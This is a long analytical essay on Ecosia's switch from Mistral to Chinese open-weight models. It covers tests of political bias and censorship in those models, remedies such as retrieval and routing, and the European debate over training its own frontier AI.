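A model uses the same parameters to answer political questions as it does for any other subject. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Chinese censors remove much of what contradicts the government's account of Xinjiang, so a model trained on Chinese websites will tend to complete a Chinese sentence about Xinjiang with that account. The University of Passau describes the same principle for Russian disinformation, where more propaganda in the training data leads to more in the output.

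Developers then fine-tune the model on sample questions paired with the answers they want, adjusting its parameters to make such answers more likely. These answers can include refusals and official positions. Developers in China have a strong reason to include them, because Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023.

Fine-tuning spreads small changes over a very large number of parameters, so there is no list of banned topics for a host to delete. Because the host copies all the parameters, the model is about as likely to refuse in Helsinki as in Beijing, given the same prompt and settings. A downloaded model may still answer some questions that the developer's chatbot blocks, since the download doesn't include any separate filter that the developer runs on its own website.

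The Portuguese state's language model, Amália, shows how such positions can spread to a European model. Its developers started from EuroLLM, another European model, and used DeepSeek to generate part of its safety training data and an Alibaba tool to sort it. In *Europe, we have a problem* (2026), Tristan Mendès France asked both models about the Xinjiang camps, the persecution of the Uyghurs, mass crimes under Mao and the shootings of June 1989. Amália answered "no" in 26 of 36 cases, including 9 of 12 in Portuguese, while EuroLLM answered "no" in none of its 36. Amália must therefore have learned the denials during its later training, most likely from the DeepSeek data.

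### Tests of Chinese positions

Mendès France, who writes a French newsletter on digital affairs, collected 4,409 answers between 23 and 31 October 2026. He asked questions in French, English and Chinese about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet, Taiwan and other subjects sensitive for Beijing. He put them to models that European companies offer, using the APIs of Mistral and of the French host OVHcloud, and also tested Amália and EuroLLM. His main measure is the share of answers that repeat the Chinese government's line or are refusals.

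When hosted by Mistral, GLM gave propaganda or refusals in 64 percent of its answers in Chinese and 47 percent of those in English. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, hosted by OVHcloud, was about two thirds overall, with 77 percent in English and 44 percent in French. One Qwen answer described 4 June 1989 as "a normal date in the calendar".

Mistral's models also did badly, but only in Chinese. Mistral Medium denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 Chinese answers and in none of the French or English ones. In Chinese, Mistral Large 4 refused to write a tweet, a poster or a tribute for the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, sometimes citing Chinese law. Mistral did not answer Mendès France's questions, so the cause is uncertain. Medium's denials came only in Chinese, which suggests that it learned them from Chinese text.

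The result for French and English is weaker than it looks because it rests on only ten answers. A model that denied the camps in a quarter of its answers would give ten answers without a denial about 6 percent of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). The American models that Mendès France tested for comparison denied the camps in 2 of 138 answers.

Mendès France did not test Ecosia or Melious, but he did test Qwen 3.5 at OVHcloud, one of the nine hosts behind Melious. He lists three of the other hosts, Scaleway, IONOS and Regolo, among the companies that sell access to Chinese models. Scaleway and IONOS offer the same Qwen 3.5. None of the hosts he checked warned customers about the bias.

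He had tested all three of the model families that Ecosia adopted a few weeks earlier, along with DeepSeek. Mendès France (2026), in *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 1*, reports almost 7,900 answers in ten languages, some of them to harmless-looking tasks such as correcting spelling or writing code:

| Model family | Propaganda or refusals, all questions | Twenty most sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|
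| DeepSeek | 61% | 67% |
| Qwen | 32% | 43% |
| Kimi | 23% | 32% |
| GLM | 9% | 14% |

Kimi answered in English that the Chinese army did not fire on civilians in June 1989. When asked in Chinese what happened on 4 June of that year, Qwen replied that it was the eve of World Environment Day.

GLM has the lowest rate in this table, yet in the later test at Mistral it reached 47 percent even in English. The difference is too large to be chance. Mendès France may have tested another version of GLM or asked harder questions, and either could change the rate a lot. The percentages therefore don't reliably show how often Ecosia's users would get such an answer. They do show that all three families sometimes give one, in European languages as well as in Chinese.

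*Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 2* (Mendès France, 2026) reports a third round of tests, on two Chinese models available through Albert API, the platform through which the French state supplies AI to its ministries. Mendès France asked each model twenty questions in French, twenty times each. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave propaganda or refusals in 86 percent of its 400 answers and a correct answer in only 4 percent. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder gave propaganda or refusals in 28 percent, or about 112 answers. Only 13 of these were refusals, and the other hundred or so stated something false or repeated Beijing's line.

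For a search engine, those hundred false answers are worse than refusals. Users can see when a chatbot has refused and go on to the ordinary search results, but they can't tell from a fluent answer that it is false.

### Tests of Russian disinformation

Mistral AI, Ecosia's former supplier, did much worse than at least one Chinese model when researchers asked about Russia. In June 2026 the Institute of the Estonian Language, which the Estonian government funds, published a comparison of 60 models. The comparison is one of six tests on the institute's public leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, which otherwise covers mostly language and knowledge.

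The institute put 75 questions to each model in English, Russian and Estonian. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the questions covered 14 propaganda narratives, such as the claim that Russia was legitimately evacuating Ukrainian children from war zones, and were worded in neutral, biased and manipulative ways. The models had no web search. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 marked each answer from 1, for repeating the Russian line, to 5, for a balanced reply, and disinformation experts at the Estonian group Propastop validated its marking.

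Desmarais (2026) reported in *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda* that all four Mistral models scored below 40 percent. At least 12 of their answers referred to sanctioned outlets such as Russia Today or Sputnik. Trabucchi reported in *European AI and the propaganda test* that Mistral's most advanced model came 47th of 60.

Anthropic's models scored highest, with Claude Fable 5 at 95.2, and The Decoder listed Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus next. An Anthropic model judged the answers, which may have helped Anthropic's models but can hardly explain why Qwen finished so far ahead of Mistral. The press coverage doesn't include scores for GLM or Kimi. Alibaba generally uses the name "Plus" for models it hosts itself, so the Qwen models Ecosia can get from a European host might score differently.

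Mistral replied that the institute had tested its "raw" models, before customers had optimised and validated them, and that its own product, Vibe Work, filters out questionable sources. Trabucchi found this technically understandable but pointed out that many users reach the models some other way. Ecosia, for example, bought access to the model through an API, so it had to do any filtering itself.

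In April 2026 NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, also found problems with Mistral's finished chatbot, Le Chat. It repeated false claims 50 percent of the time in English and 56.6 percent in French, figures that Desmarais also reported. NewsGuard blamed the Pravda network, a group of about 370 websites that seems designed to flood search engines and chatbots with Russian propaganda.

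The switch probably made Ecosia's chatbot less reliable on China and may have made it more reliable on Russia. Both conclusions are uncertain because Ecosia used Mistral's Small models. Mendès France tested Medium and Large 4, and the press reports on the Estonian test name only one of its four Mistral models, Medium 3.5.

### Government and security evaluations

Several European government bodies have examined Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service tested DeepSeek for its 2026 security report and concluded that, on Estonia's security, the model "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers". In an article for the think tank CEPA, Cook considered this finding alongside an audit by the non-profit Policy Genome and a study funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. Researchers at the China Media Project carried out the Swedish-funded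 study, according to *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*. Cook concluded from the three that content controls in DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi extend well beyond China's domestic politics, for example to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

That seems inconsistent with Qwen's high place in the Estonian language institute's ranking, but both can be true if the controls differ between subjects and versions. DeepSeek is the clearest example of a model that does badly on questions about both countries. When Mendès France asked it whether the Russian army had committed war crimes in Ukraine, it answered "no" in 6 of 20 attempts and never "yes".

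Some answers that look like propaganda may be errors. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, an audit from September 2026, tested seven models with the same questions in several languages. When asked why Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election, Qwen3.7 Plus confirmed the annulment in Russian but denied it in English and Romanian, in two of three rounds of testing. That pattern does not obviously serve anyone's interests. The model had no web search and may have recalled the event better in one language than in another.

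Political training can also affect the code a model writes. According to Mendès France, the security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek wrote insecure code in 27 percent of cases when the request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19 percent when it did not. His own test on the French state's platform used 17 coding tasks that touched on sensitive subjects. DeepSeek refused or inserted the Chinese government's position in 58 percent of its answers, and Qwen3-Coder did so in 29 percent. This risk is smaller for Ecosia because its chatbot mostly answers questions, and the reports do not list DeepSeek among the models Ecosia adopted.

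### What a search engine can do

Ecosia's strongest protection is its existing practice of basing answers on retrieved web pages. Qwen told Mendès France that the UN human rights office had published no separate report on Xinjiang in August 2022. If the report were in the prompt, the model could repeat that claim only by contradicting the text it was summarising. The same applies to the Romanian election. Users of AI Chat can count on this protection only in Web Source Mode.

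Retrieval helps less if the model refuses to discuss the subject. Mendès France asked Qwen3-Coder to summarise the Tiananmen events for a French local authority's press pack, and it refused all 15 times on the ground that Chinese law forbids discussing them. Ecosia needs a model for the same task, summarising, although a model might refuse less often when given source passages.

The retrieved pages can also be propaganda. Researchers at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence put 54 questions about Latvia's parliamentary election to four AI applications, none of them Chinese, over ten weeks. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) gives the results for 18,263 answers:

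| Language of the question | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns directly |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4% | 1.4% |

An answer can cite a source to refute it, so these figures do not measure how often answers repeat propaganda. But Policy Genome found the same tendency. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and for none of the 98 matching answers in English. Ecosia could block known propaganda sites before their text reaches the model. It has most control over Staan, the index it partly owns, but it could also filter results from other suppliers.

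Another remedy is to add instructions to the prompt, for instance to report what is in the sources and not to follow any government's position. At Tensorix's list price for GLM 5.3 Flash, 200 extra tokens of instructions would add about 5 percent to the price of the assumed request. The Swiss company Infomaniak combines instructions with filters and checks against sources such as Wikipedia for its assistant Euria, which runs partly on Qwen 3.8. Mendès France got correct answers from Euria, but he ran only a few tests and couldn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the other measures.

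Ecosia could also pay for retraining, since open weights allow anyone to fine-tune a model further. Amália is indirect evidence that this can work, because later training changed the model's political answers, although for the worse. Ecosia would need reliable examples in every language its users speak, and would have to check that the new training had not damaged other abilities. It would also need a host willing to run its private version, and would have to repeat the work whenever it adopted a new model. This is probably the least practical remedy for a company of Ecosia's size.

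Sending some topics to a different model suits Ecosia's new arrangement much better, because through Melious it can choose the model for each request. The evidence is also better here, since researchers have measured large differences between models. Suppose that Ecosia's software recognises 90 percent of the questions sensitive for Beijing and sends them to a model that fails 1.4 percent of the time, the rate at which the American models denied the camps. The rest go to a Qwen model that fails 44 percent of the time, as Qwen 3.5 did in French. The overall failure rate is then:

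0.9 × 1.4% + 0.1 × 44% ≈ 5.7%

The two rates come from different sets of questions, so the result is only an illustration. Most of the remaining failures come from questions that the software missed, so a better substitute model would hardly reduce them. Ecosia would also need different substitutes for different subjects. Mistral Medium might be adequate for a French question about Xinjiang but would be a poor choice for one about Ukraine, where Nvidia's Nemotron 3 has the better record.

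Asking another model only after the first one refuses would be simpler, but it would miss many bad answers. In the test on the French state's platform, it would have caught about half of DeepSeek V4 Flash's bad answers and only 13 of about 112 from Qwen3-Coder, because Qwen3-Coder rarely refuses.

### What Ecosia has disclosed

Ecosia does not appear to have published the questions or results of its own tests on sensitive subjects, or said whether political questions go to a particular model. Outsiders can test Ecosia's chatbot, but without the name of the model behind an answer, they can't tell which model produced a bad reply.

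The French state's platform warns in its description of DeepSeek that the model may censor some answers, but Mendès France found no such warning for Qwen3-Coder.

Ecosia has a commercial reason to be more open, because it wants public institutions as users and some have already dropped Qwen over this problem or soon after complaints. The French Treasury stopped a trial of a Qwen-based internal assistant on 23 June 2026 because of biased answers on Chinese subjects. In September the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, withdrew a Qwen-based search tool the same day internet users drew attention to it.

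## Whether Europe should train its own leading models

According to 杨, Kroll concluded from the switch that China's push for open-weight models is a big opportunity for Europe. He thinks European companies missed the first phase of the AI boom but can now build on models that others have trained and published, without spending billions to train their own frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time.

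송 wrote that the switch had reignited the argument over AI sovereignty, but that argument was already under way in Brussels. Kroll's position was close to one the president of the European Commission had taken three weeks earlier.

### The case for using models that others train

On 16 September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe did not have to develop the frontier technology itself "to be the ones who draw the greatest value from it". *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) called this a major shift. In her speech a year earlier, she had called European AI crucial for independence (heise online, *Resilience 2.0*).

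The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists the initiatives that go with the speech. On AI, the Commission wants to meet the leading developers to discuss how to "pace the frontier", work with other countries on evaluating models, and promote AI in industries where Europe has good data, such as health, transport and food production. The list doesn't include training a leading European model.

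Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a blueprint along similar lines on 30 November. He also chairs the German manufacturer Siemens (Bracy, *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam*). *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the blueprint identifies six sectors in which AI could help Europe most and proposes ten initiatives, including preventive healthcare, precision agriculture and more computing capacity. Snabe still counts European models among the four layers in which he assesses Europe's strength and sovereignty, along with governance, energy and compute, and semiconductors. He gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Benton, 2026, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*).

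Von der Leyen and Kroll agree that Europe can profit from AI without training the best models, but they have different models in mind. The strongest models are closed and American, so a company that followed von der Leyen's advice exactly could end up with the sort of supplier Ecosia had tried to leave in May. Kroll's approach relies on open-weight models, which are weaker, but a European host can run them without anyone's permission.

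### The case for building them

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, answered the politicians on 15 October in an essay titled "Build or surrender". According to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), he called leaving frontier models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake". Five days later he said on a talk show that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building such models, and that applications based on American or Chinese ones would cause "a big trade balance problem".

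Mensch's main example is the internet. He wrote that Europe left most of that technology to others and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. That is almost €600 per person in the EU. He also argued that the owner of a closed model decides its price, what customers may do with it and which versions stay available.

"We need our own models," Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, told POLITICO. He said that software companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries, and that without European models this money goes to the United States.

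Mistral AI also makes a broader political argument on a website about AI in Europe, saying that relying on foreign technology weakens Europe's voice in the world and reduces its control over its future.

Everyone in this dispute has something to gain. Mensch was planning to raise more capital and increase Mistral's computing capacity sixfold within a year. Snabe chairs a company that would benefit from public support for industrial AI, and Kroll buys models and wants low prices. Their arguments therefore have to be judged on their premises, which concern training costs, the time open-weight models need to catch up, bargaining power and skills.

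### What training costs

Kroll's figure of "billions" is about right for a frontier model but much too high for a single training run like the one for Mistral Large 4. Mistral used 3,800 processors for about two months, or roughly 5.6 million processor-hours (3,800 × 61 × 24). Assuming each processor rents for $5 to $10 an hour, the run would have cost about $28 million to $56 million.

That estimate leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. Mistral also needed a data centre with thousands of linked processors before it could start training, and it is spending €4 billion on such centres. But it can use the same processors for inference afterwards and earn some of the money back.

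Training a frontier model costs far more. Silicon Continent, a newsletter on the European economy, gives the example of a technology company that spends more than Germany's $114 billion defence budget, offers the best researchers over $100 million each and still fails to catch up with the leaders. An article published by VUB, a university in Brussels, says a European model that can compete at the top is "simply impossible". Its main reason is that the best models improve in a self-reinforcing way, so a latecomer falls further behind even while it spends.

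VUB's argument is persuasive about first place but less so about the level just below, which Zhipu and Moonshot AI have reached with far less money than the American leaders. Mistral is close behind those two, with a model that ranked eighth among open-weight models when it came out. Much of the public argument confuses reaching the frontier with staying just below it. Europe almost certainly can't reach the frontier with the sums now under discussion, but it can afford to keep training models a step below it, as Mistral already does.

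### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Kroll's strategy works only if open-weight models stay reasonably close to the best closed ones. In June, Barczentewicz guessed in *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was four to five months behind Claude Opus 4.8 and five to six months behind the strongest released models. On DeepSWE, a coding test, GLM-5.2 scored between a Claude model from February and one from April.

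The practical importance of a six-month lag depends on how fast the best models are improving. If the best model gains two points a month on some test, the lag amounts to 12 points, and at four points a month it amounts to 24. By October the best published open-weight models were 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index. A wider gap in points need not mean a longer delay, because closed models may have started improving faster.

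Silicon Continent is sceptical that weaker models, Chinese or European, can replace frontier ones. Its writer found Opus 4.8 "painful to use" after using Claude Fable, even for tasks where Opus had previously felt helpful. This is one person's impression, but it points to a real weakness in Kroll's argument, because users judge a model against the best one they know.

The weakness matters less to Ecosia than to most companies. A chatbot that summarises four web pages in two paragraphs gains little from a model that can do a week of programming by itself. But a software company may lose customers within months if its American competitor has such a model. Kroll's experience is therefore good evidence for businesses that, like his, have many short and simple tasks, but not for the European economy as a whole.

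### Bargaining power

Mensch says his warning about owners who dictate terms concerns closed models. It is a strong argument against depending on them, particularly after the US government ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign users, but it barely applies to a model file that a European host has already downloaded.

The trade argument has the same limit. A customer who pays OpenAI for an answer sends money to the United States, but when Ecosia pays Melious for an answer from Qwen, Alibaba receives nothing, because Qwen's licence allows free commercial use. The money goes to Melious and a European host, which spend it on staff, electricity and imported chips. Mistral also has to import its chips. A European company that replaces a closed American model with an open-weight Chinese one therefore improves Europe's trade balance about as much as it would by switching to Mistral.

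Open-weight models also limit what the owners of closed models can charge. In an invented example, a closed American model is worth €100 a month to a company, while an open-weight model is worth €70 and costs €10 to run. The company would gain €60 a month by using the open-weight model, so it will pay at most €40 for the American one. Without the open-weight model, it would pay up to €100. In this example, the open-weight model gives Europe the same bargaining power whoever trained it.

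Whether Europe trains its own leading models starts to matter if developers stop releasing new open-weight models. One reader who replied to Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* accepted that competition between developers would keep prices down, but called it "a big if" whether that competition would last. The reader wanted Europe to build models fast, even if they remained some steps behind.

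Europe 2031, a scenario that Frederike discusses in a Substack post, describes the worst case of this risk. Washington and Beijing ban open models outright, and Europe's only remaining leverage is the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML, which it eventually loses. The scenario's solution is for Europe to make itself indispensable by building data centres at wartime speed with American cloud companies, in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. The data centres would be for inference, so even in this scenario Europe doesn't train a frontier model of its own.

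Both governments seem unlikely to impose bans at the same time, and Frederike describes that scenario as a bet, not a forecast. A gradual decline in Chinese releases is more plausible. A European developer is a kind of insurance against that decline, and Europe has to keep paying for it even in years when it isn't needed.

### Skills

The best reason for Europe to keep training models may be that people will otherwise forget how, or never learn. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that expertise at the frontier compounds, including the ability to evaluate other people's systems. Lemke thinks Europe needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep its advantages in applying them, but does not need to win the race to build ever larger models.

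The Portuguese model Amália, which most likely learned Beijing's denials from DeepSeek's data, is a small example of what happens without that depth.

Lawfare, an American publication on national security, proposes a middle course it calls AI latency. The idea comes from nuclear deterrence, where a country can have the means to build a bomb quickly without owning one. Europe would keep the industry, institutions and talent to produce a "good enough" model quickly if it lost access to the best ones, but would not develop its own frontier system. In the meantime, it would practise by using or training open-weight models.

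Mistral trained Large 4 in under three months, but only because it already had the processors, the data and a team that had trained several models. Starting without them would probably take years. To stay able to train a leading model quickly if necessary, Europe therefore needs someone to train large models fairly regularly, and at the moment mainly Mistral does this.

The think tank CFG proposes a "CERN for AI", a public institution named after the European physics laboratory. It would have enough computing power to train frontier models under joint government control and would also do safety research. Europe would keep the skills to train such models even if Mistral failed or a foreign company bought it, but governments would have to set up the institution first and compete with private companies for researchers.

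Latency answers Kroll better than Mensch's essay does. It accepts that most European companies should use whichever open-weight model suits them, as Ecosia does, but still gives a reason to pay for training in Europe.

### How the press read Ecosia's decision

French writers mostly saw the switch as a setback. Onizuka wrote in the headline that European sovereignty had taken a "coup de bambou", a French expression for a sudden blow and a pun on China, and expected some annoyance in Paris. Cadot stressed that a company known as a showcase for green and European technology had replaced Mistral, the French champion. Atlantico presented the switch as a rift between France and Germany.

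In Spain, Alcolea found it contradictory that Ecosia, which had built its name partly on independence from non-European technology, was leaving Mistral for Chinese models when it could at least have gone back to ChatGPT. Alcolea also observed that none of Kroll's many reasons made Mistral look good.

German coverage was more restrained. heise online reported the change without judging it, though it labelled its social media post with both "open source", the main attraction of the Chinese models, and "censorship", the main objection to them.

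The most favourable reading came from China. According to ITBear's *德国环保搜索引擎Ecosia弃用Mistral，转投中国开源模型*, Europe's dream of autonomy had run into reality, and companies in a commercial market will choose the technology that performs best overall, whatever its origin. ITBear attributed part of this analysis to unnamed experts. 杨 reported Kroll's argument about Europe's opportunity without comment, and TechNode, which covers Chinese technology in English, reported only the facts.

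These reactions are a small sample, and nearly all of them rest on the same interview. The writers who saw a setback judged the models by where their developers are, while ITBear judged them by price and performance. Neither approach gives much weight to who runs the model, which determines whether a foreign company or government can cut Ecosia off at short notice. The switch barely increased that risk. It did hurt Mistral's reputation as Europe's champion, and the company could lose customers who chose it for that reason.

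### How much one customer's departure shows

Ecosia's business can't have been worth much to Mistral. At list price, the assumed request to Small 4 costs $0.00063, so 500,000 requests a day, the old figure for AI Overviews, would bring in about $115,000 a year. The chatbot's request volume is unknown, but even ten times that revenue would be little over $1 million.

Mistral's annualised revenue passed $400 million in early 2026, according to *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*, a blog post by Kilo, which sells coding tools. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so Mistral was earning about $33 million a month. On these figures, ten times the Overviews traffic would still bring in less than 0.3 percent of Mistral's revenue. Mistral's goal of €1 billion in revenue for 2026 is a much bigger test of its business, because it would have to earn on average about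 three times as much per month as it did early in the year.

Other customers chose Mistral. Mozilla, which has similar needs to Ecosia because it also puts AI into a product for browsing the web, teamed up with Mistral three weeks before Kroll's interview. Mistral AI's *Mistral x Mozilla* advertises the result as open, private and multilingual AI for the browser. Mistral also works with SAP, Germany's largest software company, on AI for the public sector, where buyers may care more about having a European supplier than Ecosia did.

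Chinese models are easy to buy from European hosts, including T-Systems (Deutsche Telekom's IT services arm), Scaleway and IONOS. But their availability doesn't prove that anyone uses them, and some of these hosts also sell Mistral's models.

There seems to be no reliable public count of how many European companies use Mistral's models or Chinese ones. Revenue is a poor measure of use, because a company that downloads Qwen pays Alibaba nothing, while Mistral's income also includes payments for computing capacity and custom work. Download counts don't distinguish a company that tried a model once from one that answers a million questions a day with it. The most useful figure would be the number of tokens that European hosts process for each model, but only the hosts have it.

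Ecosia's departure is also weak evidence about whether Europe can sustain a model developer, because leaving was so easy. A company that can switch that easily will do so for a moderate saving, and may come back when the next model appears. The departure does show that Mistral's European identity alone was not enough to keep a sympathetic customer. Losing large customers with long contracts would be much stronger evidence.

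Kilo recommended hosting Chinese open-weight models in European data centres now while also funding Mistral "like infrastructure, not like a startup". Kilo is a vendor and its figures need caution, but the two policies are compatible, as Mistral's decision to host GLM also suggests.

### What the EU plans to pay for

In late 2026 the EU's plans were mostly about computing capacity. The largest item is a set of "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. On 13 November von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven of them for about €30 billion, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The main plans are:

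| Plan | Status in November 2026 | Size or goal | Training or running models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gigafactories | Planned | Seven centres, about €30 billion | Both |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Published by the Commission | Triple the EU's computing capacity and raise demand for sovereign cloud services | Either, but the cloud part favours running |
| Industrial AI blueprint | Recommendations under review | 15 percent of the world's computing capacity by 2030 | Mainly using AI in industry |
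| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | Proposed with the Quantum Act | Close the investment gap in critical technologies | Neither directly; it would invest in companies |

The Commission intends the gigafactories to help start-ups develop, train and deploy advanced models. The same processors can do all of this work, so how much of each they do will depend on who gets time on them. Training a large model occupies thousands of processors for weeks, whereas a centre can sell inference to many customers by the minute. Unless a rule reserves time for training, operators will probably prefer whichever use pays better, and a European gigafactory could spend most of its time running Chinese or American models.

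The sums also show that the Commission is not trying to match the leaders. The €30 billion (about $35 billion) is less than a third of what Silicon Continent's example company spends, and Europe would divide it among seven sites. It would still pay for a great many training runs on the scale of Large 4.

Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Soares and Jahangir that the EU had begun to take digital sovereignty more seriously but had not managed to reduce its dependencies. More computing capacity alone will not reduce them, since the chips come largely from Nvidia. The added capacity does make Kroll's approach easier, because more hosts in Europe would compete to run the models he wants.

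The most direct European support for training has been equity investment. The Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led Mistral's September funding round, announced eight days before von der Leyen's speech. Mistral can spend the money on training its next model or on data centres where it runs Zhipu's model.
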